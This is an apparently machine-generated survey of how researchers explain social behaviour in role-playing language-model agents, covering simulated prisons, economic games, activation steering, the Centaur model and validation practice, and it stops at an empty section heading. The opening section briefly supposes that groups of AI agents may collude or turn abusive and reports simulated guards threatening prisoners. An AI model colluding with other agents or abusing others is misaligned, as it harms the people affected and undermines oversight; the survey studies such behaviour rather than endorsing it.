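# Behavioural and mechanistic explanations of social behaviour in role-playing language-model agents

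## How role-playing agents work and what there is to explain

A large language model is a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers turn the model into a role-playing agent by writing a prompt (the text for the model to continue) that describes a person or an office-holder and asks for that person's next words or choice. The role can be a prison guard, a survey respondent of a certain age and religion, a user of a social network or a player in an economic game. In a multi-agent simulation, the output of one agent becomes input to others over repeated turns.

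Social scientists run these simulations because experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some, such as a mock prison, are hard to justify. Safety researchers run them because AI agents increasingly work alongside other AI agents, and a group of them may collude, copy one another's mistakes or turn abusive. Both fields have now produced many reports of agents that share money, cooperate, conform or bully. It is much less clear why the agents do so, partly because the question has several meanings. Separating those meanings requires knowing what happens in a single turn.

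### One turn of a role-play

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (*I Want to Break Free!*, 2024) simulated one guard and one prisoner in a setting modelled on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which college students played both roles. Each agent's prompt has a shared section and a private one. The shared section describes the prison and sets rules of communication (speak in the first person, do not narrate). In some runs it also includes a note that the conversation is part of a study inspired by the Stanford experiment, or a warning that abusive language may occur. The private section identifies both agents and gives the recipient a personality and a goal. The guard's personality may be abusive, respectful or unspecified, and its goal is always to keep order. The prisoner's personality may be rebellious, peaceful or unspecified, and its goal is either to escape or to win an extra hour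 in the yard.

The guard speaks first. A controlling program sends the guard's prompt to the model and stores the reply. It then adds that reply to the prisoner's prompt and sends this prompt to the model. The prisoner's reply goes into the guard's next prompt, and so on until the guard has sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. One model can play both roles, in which case "guard" and "prisoner" are names for two texts that it continues. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for generating dialogues, formalises this arrangement with a schedule that fixes whose turn it is and one underlying model that runs with the active role's settings.

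The controlling program has to do all this because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, treats the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The model's parameters stay the same from one call to the next, so the next prompt must include anything that should carry over. The textbook uses the term "harness" for the surrounding code that builds prompts and keeps track of what has happened.

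An agent's "memory" is therefore text that someone chose to include in its prompt, and it doesn't have to record what the agent did. In a role-play prompt from *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), a small model receives a demographic description of a survey participant, an instruction to answer as that person, and a list of questions that "you" answered previously. The answers on the list came from the participant, not the model.

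Larger simulations have more elaborate harnesses. In the artificial social network of *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), each turn opens with a recap of the agent's recent posts, its most frequent partners and the replies it has received. The agent then sees a reminder of its persona and a feed of other agents' posts. The model must respond by creating a post, writing a comment or opening a thread to read. If it opens a thread, it is prompted again for a post or comment, and after six calls without one the harness records the turn as exhausted. An agent can stay silent only by reaching this limit, so how talkative the agents seem may partly reflect the harness.

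Roles also differ in how much they specify. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a label such as "caregiver" leaves open how the agent should interpret a situation or resolve a conflict. They recommend a persona with a stable core (traits, values, responsibilities) and a changing state (current priorities, the standing of each relationship) that the harness updates and inserts at every step. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, but it makes clear that an agent's consistency over time may come from the code around the model.

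An agent may not keep to its role even when the role is carefully described. Campedelli and colleagues discarded conversations in which an agent spoke out of turn or the two agents swapped roles. This removed 1.5% of the runs for Command-r, 72.75% for Mixtral and 90.5% for Mistral2, so they left Mixtral and Mistral2 out of their analysis.

### From prompt to reply

The model uses the same kind of computation to produce a guard's threat as it does to produce a weather report. *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) describes this computation for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

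The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 128,256. It replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector at the word "you" can come to reflect who is speaking to whom, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds its result to it:

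hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

Here hₖ is the vector at one position after layer k, and Fₖ is that layer's computation, including attention. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again to get the next one.

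The model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They change with every prompt, while the parameters stay fixed. For a prompt of 500 tokens, the residual stream alone contains about 65 million activations (500 positions × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers each).

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so an early layer's output can persist to the end. Researchers can also add a vector of their own, such as one that corresponds to the difference between selfishness and generosity. This is called steering, and it is an important method in later sections.

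When a prompt asks for one word, Cooperate or Defect, the model assigns a probability to each before it produces either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3-8B on 100 prompts for a game with these two choices, each with an invented history of earlier rounds. They report that the model gave Defect the higher probability every time, but that Defect's share of the two words' combined probability averaged only 0.607. Recording only the more likely word would hide how narrow that preference was. The figure holds only for those prompts, which lacked the usual chat formatting. When the same model played actual games with that formatting and gave one-word answers, it defected in almost every round, even though the program drew its tokens partly at random. Random draws can make two runs of the same game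 differ, so researchers who use them repeat their runs. When a prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, the reasoning becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can shift the probabilities of the final word, whether or not it states the real grounds for the choice.

### The games

Economic games are popular in this field because they reduce social behaviour to a number or a single word, with known consequences for each player.

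In the dictator game, one player decides how much money another receives, and the other has no say. In Ma's version, both players start with $20 and the dictator gets another $20 to divide, so giving $10 leaves each with $30. In a variant, the dictator can also take up to $20 from the other player. Researchers interpret giving as generosity because the dictator gets nothing in return.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. For example, if the proposer offers $3 out of $10, the proposer keeps $7 only if the responder accepts. A generous offer is harder to interpret than it would be if the responder couldn't refuse, since it may come from fairness or from fear of refusal.

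*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) uses a trust game in which a sender starts with $10 and gives any amount N to a receiver. The experimenter triples N, and the receiver may send back any part R of the tripled sum. The sender ends with 10 − N + R dollars and the receiver with 3N − R. The paper also uses a dictator game with the same sums, in which the sender knows the receiver cannot return anything. The difference between the amounts sent in the two games estimates how much of the sending depends on hope of a return.

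A public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Suppose four players have $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $20. If one keeps the $10 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $25 and the others with $15. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in, so each earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If all four contribute nothing, each ends with $10.

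The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players and two choices. These are the payoffs that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation.

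*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with a weaker incentive to defect than the dilemma above, with payoffs taken from an earlier experiment with humans. Players get 7 each for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for any choice against a defector. A player whose partner defects therefore loses nothing by cooperating, so one player cooperating while the other defects is also an equilibrium by the definition above.

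Repeating a game with no known last round can add equilibria. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) distinguishes the equilibrium of a single round from those of the repeated game, where defecting after every history is still an equilibrium but not the only one. If two players each cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever, cooperating earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 from then on. If a player values each next round at δ times the present one, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ is at least one half. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tell their models only that there will be "many rounds", and they score play by its distance from the single-round equilibrium, so steady cooperation counts as a large deviation even though it need not be a mistake.

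Payoffs alone do not determine behaviour, even among humans. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma 57% of the time when a human decided for the other player and 49% when an AI did.

### Three things "why" can mean

Suppose the simulated guard starts to threaten the prisoner halfway through the conversation, and someone asks why.

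The person may want to know which input changed the behaviour. It may have been the word "abusive" in the guard's description, or the mention of the Stanford experiment. Researchers test this by varying one part of the prompt while holding the others fixed. Campedelli and colleagues crossed five combinations of personality with two prisoner goals, the presence or absence of the study notice and of the risk warning, and five models. They ran each of the resulting 200 scenarios ten times. This is a behavioural, or black-box, test because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Isolating a cause can be hard because even short prompts contain many candidates. The prisoner's dilemma prompt of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos has five elements that could each drive the choice: the name of the game, a payoff table, the loaded words "Cooperate" and "Defect", an instruction to maximise one's own payoff,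 and a statement that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium.

The question may instead concern the internal mechanism, the computation inside one model that turns the prompt into the threat. Two prompts can produce the same threat through different computations, so a list of the prompts that work cannot show which computation occurred. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two grades of evidence about mechanisms. Researchers can train a simple classifier to read some property, such as the other player's last move, from the activations. This shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The textbook rates this second grade the strongest evidence for claims about machine cognition, but finds it scarce. There is almost none for the capacities it surveys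 in agents studied in interaction with others.

The third reading attributes the behaviour to the exchanges between agents. The guard's insult enters the prisoner's prompt, the prisoner's defiance enters the guard's, and the quarrel may escalate although neither opening prompt called for one. This is an interaction mechanism, and Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, argue that it deserves study at its own level. They list the interaction rules a designer can vary: who may address whom, which outputs reach which agents and with what delay, whether agents act at once or in turn, what past exchanges the harness retains or summarises, and which tools and scoring rules agents have. If a group pattern changes when researchers shuffle the turn order or cut the memory, that is some evidence that the altered feature is part of the cause. If the pattern persists, the feature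 probably does not matter much.

Even very good knowledge of single agents does not settle this last question. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the general problem of predicting a population from the measured responses of its individual members. Earlier successful predictions were for groups in which any agent could meet any other. On a network, the connections determine what information reaches each agent, so the same model with the same persona can receive quite different prompts depending on its position. In one arrangement of the experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, for example, 625 agents were placed on a grid, and each agent's prompt summarised only its neighbours' latest choices and payoffs.

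### Explaining the model and explaining people

Fully answering all three questions would explain the simulation, but would not by itself explain how real guards, voters or donors behave. Ma distinguishes whether a concept such as gender has a meaningful internal representation that affects the model's decisions from whether those decisions match what people do. Testing that match requires a comparison with human data, which studying the model's activations cannot replace.

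Agents can reproduce the behaviour of a human group through a different process. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a model whose population matched human players in how cooperation declined early and then levelled off. But its individual agents differed less from one another than people do, and they responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices. A full account of that model's computation would therefore explain a process that people apparently do not share. The next section discusses how much a matching outcome can establish by itself.

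The comparison with humans is unnecessary when the aim is to explain the models' own behaviour. Campedelli and colleagues, for example, say they are not trying to replicate human dynamics. They want to know how language models behave when one has authority over another, because models may soon hold such positions.

### Whose activations researchers can study

Behavioural tests work on any model that accepts a prompt. Internal analysis requires the model's activations, which outsiders can get only from open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, record its activations and change them. Ma's method, for instance, works on Llama or DeepSeek but not on a closed model, which outsiders can use only by sending and receiving text. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the need for weights restricts this research mostly to small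 models and narrow tasks. Developers can examine their own strongest systems, and some have published results, but others cannot easily replicate them.

Even with open models, size limits how closely researchers can examine them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters play games, but intervened only on the smallest, Llama-3-8B, and made lighter checks on two of the larger ones. When asked for a one-word answer in the prisoner's dilemma, the model they examined most closely nearly always defected, while the other three cooperated in every round. Llama-3-8B also dates from 2024, so applying a finding about its internal mechanism to the strongest current systems means extrapolating across both size and generation.

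## Why reproducing a social behaviour does not explain it

Critics of role-playing experiments dispute the inference that because the agents behaved as people do, they also work as people do, or will at least keep resembling people in the next experiment. They rarely dispute the outputs themselves. Their objection has four steps.

1. Different processes can produce the same output in a given set of situations.
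2. A test that records only outputs in those situations cannot tell the processes apart.
3. Processes that agree in the tested situations may disagree in others.
4. So a match in the tested situations does not, by itself, justify claims about untested ones, or about which process was at work.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* that if entirely different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a social scientist running a simulation cannot isolate the causal process that a theory is about. Nor can they strengthen or weaken that process to see what follows.

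### Two agents that give half

Take Ma's dictator game, in which each player starts with $20 and the dictator gets another $20 to divide. Now invent two agents. The Halver gives away half of the sum on the table. The Equaliser gives whatever leaves both players with the same total. If d and r are the starting balances of the dictator and the recipient, and g is the gift, the Equaliser solves

d + 20 − g = r + g, which gives g = (d + 20 − r)/2

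Suppose an agent with a balance of $20 receives another $20 to share with a recipient. A Halver gives half of the new money, while an Equaliser gives whatever makes the two players' totals equal. If the recipient also starts with $20, both give $10, so repeating the game with these balances can't show which rule an agent follows. If the recipient starts with $40, the Halver still gives $10, but the Equaliser gives nothing, because both players already have $40.

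This changed game separates the Halver from the Equaliser, but other rules could also produce a gift of $10. A third agent might always answer "10", perhaps because that number often follows "$20" in its training text. Another change, such as doubling the sum to be divided, would distinguish this agent from the Halver.

| | Original game | Recipient starts with $40 | Sum to divide is $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
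| **Halver** | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| **Equaliser** | $10 | $0 | $20 |
| **Always "10"** | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Suppose human players also give $10 in the original game. All three agents then match the human data perfectly, but they make different predictions about whether people give to someone richer.

The changed games use only outputs, so Step 2 is easy to overstate. Behavioural tests can distinguish processes as long as they include a situation in which the processes produce different outputs. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make this precise. They use the term "equifinality" for different routes to one outcome, as when one negotiator wins a discount by persuasion and another by threats. Let π be an agent's policy (its rule for acting), M(π) its score on some measure, and φ(π) the property a researcher cares about. If two policies have the same M but a different φ, M does not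 identify φ. A behavioural test is a further measurement, B, that differs whenever φ differs. In the example of the games, M is the gift in the original game, φ is the rule, and B is a whole row of the table.

B works for these three agents. It would fail for a fourth that behaves like the Equaliser until the sum exceeds $1,000 and then keeps everything. No finite list of games can exclude every such agent. Experiments on people have the same limit, and nobody concludes that psychology is impossible. The objection matters only to the extent that there is reason to take a rival explanation seriously.

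When a language model reproduces a social behaviour, there is usually more than one possible explanation. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a story that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and while he is out his mother moves it to a green one. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. A model that answers "blue" may be keeping track of what Maxi believes, but it may also have memorised the story, which is widely available online, or be relying on a surface cue. When researchers altered such stories in ways that should change the answer, for instance by giving the cupboards transparent doors, earlier models performed much worse.

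There is also less reason to fill in the gaps with common sense when the subject is a model. People are broadly alike, so an observer who sees a person give half can guess a good deal about what that person will do next. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn against making the same kind of guess about models, which can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it in ways that no person who could define it would.

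Cherep and colleagues cite an example of the same problem from robotics. On the usual benchmarks for walking robots, a simple oscillator that used no sensor data was competitive with controllers that had learned to use it. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillator kept working.

### From a pattern to a proposed mechanism

In agent-based models, which long predate language models, the programmer writes the rule that each agent follows, lets many agents interact, and checks whether a familiar pattern, such as residential segregation, emerges. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) notes that producing a pattern this way does not establish that the mechanism is unique or empirically valid, because other rules may produce something similar. The problem is worse when a language model plays the agents.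 The programmer writes a description in ordinary language and the language model interprets it, so the programmer may not even know which rule produced the pattern.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) sets out what such a simulation would need to count as an explanation. It starts from two terms in the philosophy of science: generative sufficiency, which is a simulation's ability to reproduce the target pattern, and a phenomenal model, which reproduces the pattern but contains no information about the mechanism behind it. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can simulate human skill at multiplication, because sliding one along the other adds the logarithms, but most people do not multiply that way. The sticks would match a class of schoolchildren on easy problems, but they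 would not reproduce the children's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

Zhao and colleagues adopt the definition of a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, a model must meet Craver and David Kaplan's 3M (model-to-mechanism mapping) requirement. The variables in the model must correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. Anyone who offers the Equaliser as an explanation of human giving is therefore claiming that people register both players' balances and that a change in either balance causes a change in the gift. The proposal is an explanation rather than a summary of the data because both claims could turn out false.

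Zhao and colleagues then write a model as a set of four components:

M = (S, T, I, E)

S is the simulation, which consists of the code, agents, environment and update rules. T is the target phenomenon, defined so that an observer can tell whether it has occurred. I is the modeller's intent, which includes a hypothesis about how T arises and a mapping from parts of S to parts of the world. E is the evidence. Each component depends on the earlier ones. Without a target and a hypothesis, for example, there is no claim for the evidence to support.

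### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

The four components give a scale with four levels, which Zhao and colleagues illustrate with an invented simulation of a social network.

At Level 0 there is only S. For example, a team puts language-model agents on the network, lets them post and reply, and watches what happens. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, is also at Level 0. Such a model has no mechanism to get right or wrong, because it isn't meant to explain any phenomenon.

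Adding a defined target brings the simulation to Level 1. The team now defines polarisation as a certain clustering of sentiment scores over time, adjusts the simulation until the clustering appears, and finds that human annotators consider the discussions believable. This is a phenomenal model. It shows that polarisation can arise among such agents, and it might forecast polarisation on a very similar platform. It does not show whether the prompts, the shape of the network or the recommendation algorithm is responsible. The team could have obtained the pattern by telling the agents to be furious partisans, because Level 1 requires only that S produce T. Zhao and colleagues assign most tests of language models in economic games to Level 1.

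Level 2 requires a hypothesis and a mapping from the simulation to the real system. The team proposes that agents engage with posts that fit their initial views, and that the feed amplifies this by promoting popular posts. Agents stand for users, and the simulated feed stands for a real one. Switching off the feed's ranking now tests the hypothesis, because the result could contradict it. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents move when too few neighbours share their colour, is also at Level 2. It shows that mild preferences are enough to segregate a city, but Schelling did not take the threshold for moving from data about a real city.

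For language-model agents, the mapping requires a further assumption. A modeller who interprets a model's next-token probabilities as the reactions of a 60-year-old conservative voter assumes that the training data captured how such voters behave. Zhao and colleagues regard this as an empirical question for each domain and an open problem in general.

Evidence supports the components of a Level 3 model. The team sets the agents' initial views from a regional survey, copies the ranking function from a real platform's documentation, and shows that weaker amplification reduces polarisation, as earlier empirical work would suggest. The standard example from before language models is the Artificial Anasazi model of a valley in what is now Arizona between 800 and 1350. It estimates harvests from tree rings and soil analysis, and households' needs from anthropological studies. The simulation reproduces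 the valley's population collapse and abandonment. Level 3 covers a range, because evidence can always be stronger or more direct. The far end of that range is Level Ω, a simulation known for certain to contain the real mechanism, which Zhao and colleagues consider unreachable.

At a higher level, more of a model's commitments can be shown wrong, but the model is not necessarily more useful. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which a university's emergency preparedness team helped design simulations. The team put little faith in the predictions, but a simulated evacuation that went wrong reminded them of things they knew and had not written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps.

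In the simulated prison of Campedelli and colleagues, the prompts and turn order supply S, and a count of abusive messages would supply T. As a model of real prisons, which Campedelli and colleagues did not intend, the simulation stops at Level 1, since nobody has proposed that a language model's processing of the word "abusive" in a prompt corresponds to anything in a human guard. Zhao and colleagues would also give Level 1 to a study of language models for their own sake, since they put simulations that merely characterise the agents there. That seems too low for this design. If the question is how language models treat each other under unequal authority, the agents do not stand for anyone else, so little mapping is needed. The experiment also varies personalities, goals and warnings separately, which provides evidence about which inputs cause the abuse.

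The scale is also hard to apply. Zhao and a colleague independently rated 15 papers from a review of validation practice. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.207, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One rater gave the top level to simulations that the other put at Level 0. Much of the disagreement came from papers that presented evidence about single agents as evidence about the group. For example, one paper showed that its agents shared news according to their personalities and friendships, and presented this as evidence that fake news spread through the group in a realistic pattern. When the raters scored agents and groups separately, agreement rose to 0.503 for agents but only to 0.255 for groups, and some of the gain may reflect practice.

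Zhao and colleagues concluded that their definition of evidence was too broad, since almost any evidence got a paper to Level 3. The news-diffusion paper reached Level 3 for its group-level claims, even though they had singled it out for confusing the two levels. They then turned the scale into a checklist, which is the better way to use it. Checking whether a paper states a target, a mapping and evidence that could refute the mapping is much more informative than the final score.

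### The case for studying behaviour anyway

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, defend studying agents by observing them in context, changing their surroundings to test hypotheses, and interpreting the results with theories from psychology, economics and sociology. They do not reject the study of model internals, but argue that negotiation, coordination and deception rarely come from the model alone and appear when it has memory, tools, a history and other agents to deal with. They write that "the model is to behavior what the brain is to action", meaning that the model makes behaviour possible but does not determine it.

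Taken literally, the second half of that claim is too strong. The parameters and the prompt together do determine the probability of every next token. But the parameters do not determine which prompts an agent will receive, so a researcher who understood the computation perfectly would know how the guard responds to an insult, but not whether the prisoner will insult the guard. The programme has a good case for its real argument, which is about where the useful regularities are.

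Behavioural experiments can also establish causes, without anyone examining a model's activations. Cherep and colleagues built a system that sits between an agent and a shopping website and can change a price, a rating or a nudge while leaving everything else on the page alone. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these signals. In other experiments, the researchers used sequences of actions, rather than final scores, to distinguish agents that searched for the best option from agents that settled for a good enough one. The sequences revealed brittle rules of thumb that were not always visible in the payoffs.

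So the objection at the start of this section applies fully to matching, where a researcher notes that agents and people reached similar results. It applies less to controlled variation, which at least shows what the behaviour depends on.

Cherep and colleagues relate the two kinds of research using an idea from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system needs explanation at several levels: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what physical form. The Halver and the Equaliser differ in what they compute, so in some game they will give different amounts. But two Equalisers could differ only in procedure, with one solving the equation above and the other moving a dollar at a time until the balances match. As long as an equal split in whole dollars is possible, they give the same amount in every game, and only examining their workings could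 tell them apart. On this division of labour, behavioural tests find a pattern worth explaining, and interpretability research investigates how the model implements it. Cherep and colleagues add that findings about internal circuits are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments.

### Does prediction need a mechanism?

A simulation of human participants that has predicted behaviour well across some range of situations could be useful within that range even if it doesn't explain the mechanism behind the behaviour. The best precedent, given in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), is AlphaFold. This AI system, whose developers won a Nobel Prize, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence without modelling the physical process of folding.

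Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. A barometer helps to forecast the weather although it does not cause it, and where people can check forecasts against outcomes, checking may be enough. The problem arises when people want to intervene, because moving the barometer's needle does not change the weather.

The reply is correct, then, for anyone who can state the validated range, and Hullman and colleagues explain how to do so. The researcher defines a finite population of scenarios in advance, draws some at random, runs those with people, and uses one part of the results to choose the prompt and another to measure its accuracy. For the dictator game, the population might be every combination of five starting balances for each player and four sums to divide, which makes 100 games. The researcher could use a random draw of 30 to estimate the average error over all 100. The estimate would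 hold even if the model had memorised some of the games, and the researcher would not need to know whether the model was a Halver. The estimate would not apply to games outside that population, such as one in which the recipient can refuse the gift.

Most studies find a match between model and human behaviour in one setting and suggest that it extends to related ones. Hullman and colleagues point out that this inference requires, among other things, that the tested scenarios were not in the model's training data, which outsiders usually cannot verify for the largest commercial models.

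Even a low error rate can produce misleading estimates. Suppose a model predicts donations, overestimating by $1 for supporters of one party and underestimating by $1 for supporters of the other. Each prediction is nearly right, and the errors average out to zero if the groups are the same size, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by $2. If the true difference is $2, the simulation will show either a $4 difference or none. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

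The most ambitious attempt so far to predict human behaviour is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the data covered over 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports that it predicted people's choices better than specialised cognitive models in almost every experiment. Orr and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

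In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information that a participant would need from the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced with an order to answer "J" every time, and on two when only the sequence of past choices was left. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as how often people repeat a choice, rather than on an understanding of the task. The result with the misleading order is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the text that followed showed a participant who kept disobeying the order, and a good predictor should learn to disregard it. The result with only past choices is stronger evidence. However, Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it was using some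 of the content.

Other models can fit the data almost as well as Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compared several language models on one decision task and found no statistically significant difference between Centaur and Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model. The paper calls inferring similar underlying computation from similar behaviour the "ascription fallacy". If two differently trained models fit human choices about equally well, the fit alone cannot show that either works as people do.

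Namazova and colleagues raised the most serious problem for simulations of social behaviour, which is that a model can predict people's choices well and still fail to simulate them. In the usual test, the model is given everything a participant has done so far and predicts the next choice. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own choices. Their example is a game with two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats the player's previous choice will predict an attentive player quite well, since it is wrong mainly around the switch. But when the rule plays the game itself, it tends to stay with its first option forever, even after the odds swap.

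Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted choices in this game better than the original Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted poorly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama adapted more realistically, though realism here was judged against a standard learning model, not human players. In another task, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with people, who explore more when they have more choices left to make. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern when it played by itself. This result conflicts with the paper *Centaur*, which had presented free-running simulations of the same kind of task as evidence of human-like behaviour.

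By the third or fourth turn of any multi-agent simulation, the agents are responding to a history that they wrote themselves. A good record at predicting the next move in human histories does not validate a model for this use. Validation has to cover the model's intended use as well as the topics.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar failure outside psychology. Models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance fell sharply when researchers introduced valid but unusual detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions also contained many impossible streets.

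Prediction can still help with explanation. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers have used Centaur as a benchmark. They refine a simple, interpretable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. The remaining gap in predictive accuracy shows how much regularity in the data the simpler model has yet to capture.

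### How far down an explanation must go

Explaining a social behaviour takes more than a matching output, but a demand for the complete mechanism would be impossible to meet. Zhao and colleagues note that evidence for a mechanism at one level of detail raises new questions about how each of its parts works. Tests also never bear on one hypothesis alone. When a simulation of polarisation fails to match the data, the fault may lie in the feed, the personas, the language model or the measure of polarisation. For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues let a modeller leave the lower levels unexplained when the purpose allows it, and Pierucci and colleagues propose their own conditions for accounts of interaction.

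A workable rule is to stop adding detail once the explanation predicts what would happen under the changes the questioner has in mind, and more detail would not alter the answer. An economist who asks whether an agent gives less to richer recipients can stop at "it equalises the balances", if enough varied games support that. The difference between the two Equalisers doesn't affect the economist's answer, but it matters to an engineer who plans to retrain the agent or alter its activations, because the same change could disable one procedure and leave the other intact.

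The rule also applies to groups. Suppose a researcher replaces the language model in the polarisation study with another that reacts to posts in the same way, and the polarisation remains. The first model's reactions are then part of the explanation of the polarisation, but the computation that produces them is not. This holds only while the two models react in the same way, and they may react differently to an unfamiliar kind of post.

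Looking inside the model may not reveal a simple mechanism either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models develop internal structures analogous to some kinds of human understanding, but that these are spread over "a motley mix of mechanisms". Van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that models do arithmetic with many small heuristics, each handling a narrow pattern of numbers. If generosity works the same way, an agent that gives half may do so through one process when the prompt mentions fairness and another when it mentions a round sum. A list of such processes would be longer and clumsier than "equalise the balances", but researchers could use it to predict which prompts will make the agent stop equalising them.

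## Comparing simulated groups with human groups

Researchers usually defend a simulation of social behaviour by showing that its agents resemble people. The strength of that evidence depends on what they compared, and in most published work they compared rather little.

### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations that aim to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025, found 209 papers, followed up the references of the relevant ones, and kept 35. They excluded systems built to complete tasks and studies in which agents never influence one another, such as simulated opinion surveys. One person coded all the papers, so a second coder might have reached slightly different counts.

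The review distinguishes objective validation, which compares a simulation statistically with human data or an established model, from subjective validation, in which someone judges whether the output looks right. Of the 35 papers, 22 relied mainly on subjective validation, and 15 used nothing else.

The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), crowd-workers or other language models. Language models are questionable judges because they tend to favour their own output, and people are not much better because they struggle to tell AI text from human text. Larooij and Törnberg add, in the preprint of their review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), that it is fairly easy to design a test that even poor simulations will pass, for example by asking judges whether a given text came from an AI instead of showing it next to a human one.

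The subjective category also includes informal comparisons with well-known social patterns, so "believability" doesn't quite describe all 22 papers. Some of these patterns are very easy to reproduce. One paper validated its network by showing the friendship paradox, which is that most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. A version that compares averages holds mathematically in any network whose members have different numbers of friends, so it would appear even if agents chose their friends at random.

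Simulated groups tend to look less like human groups in objective comparisons. In a simulation of Reddit, an early like or dislike swayed later agents more than it sways people. Agents also write longer and more polite messages than human users.

A simulation can closely match human behaviour on a measure that is irrelevant to its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg use a standard called operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations it is meant to cover. If a simulation is meant to show how a change in a social network's ranking algorithm affects polarisation, its agents need to share and react to posts as users do. Showing that they write like users doesn't help unless the algorithm uses writing style. Larooij and Törnberg found that even studies with objective measures rarely met this standard.

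### Why language models may make validation harder

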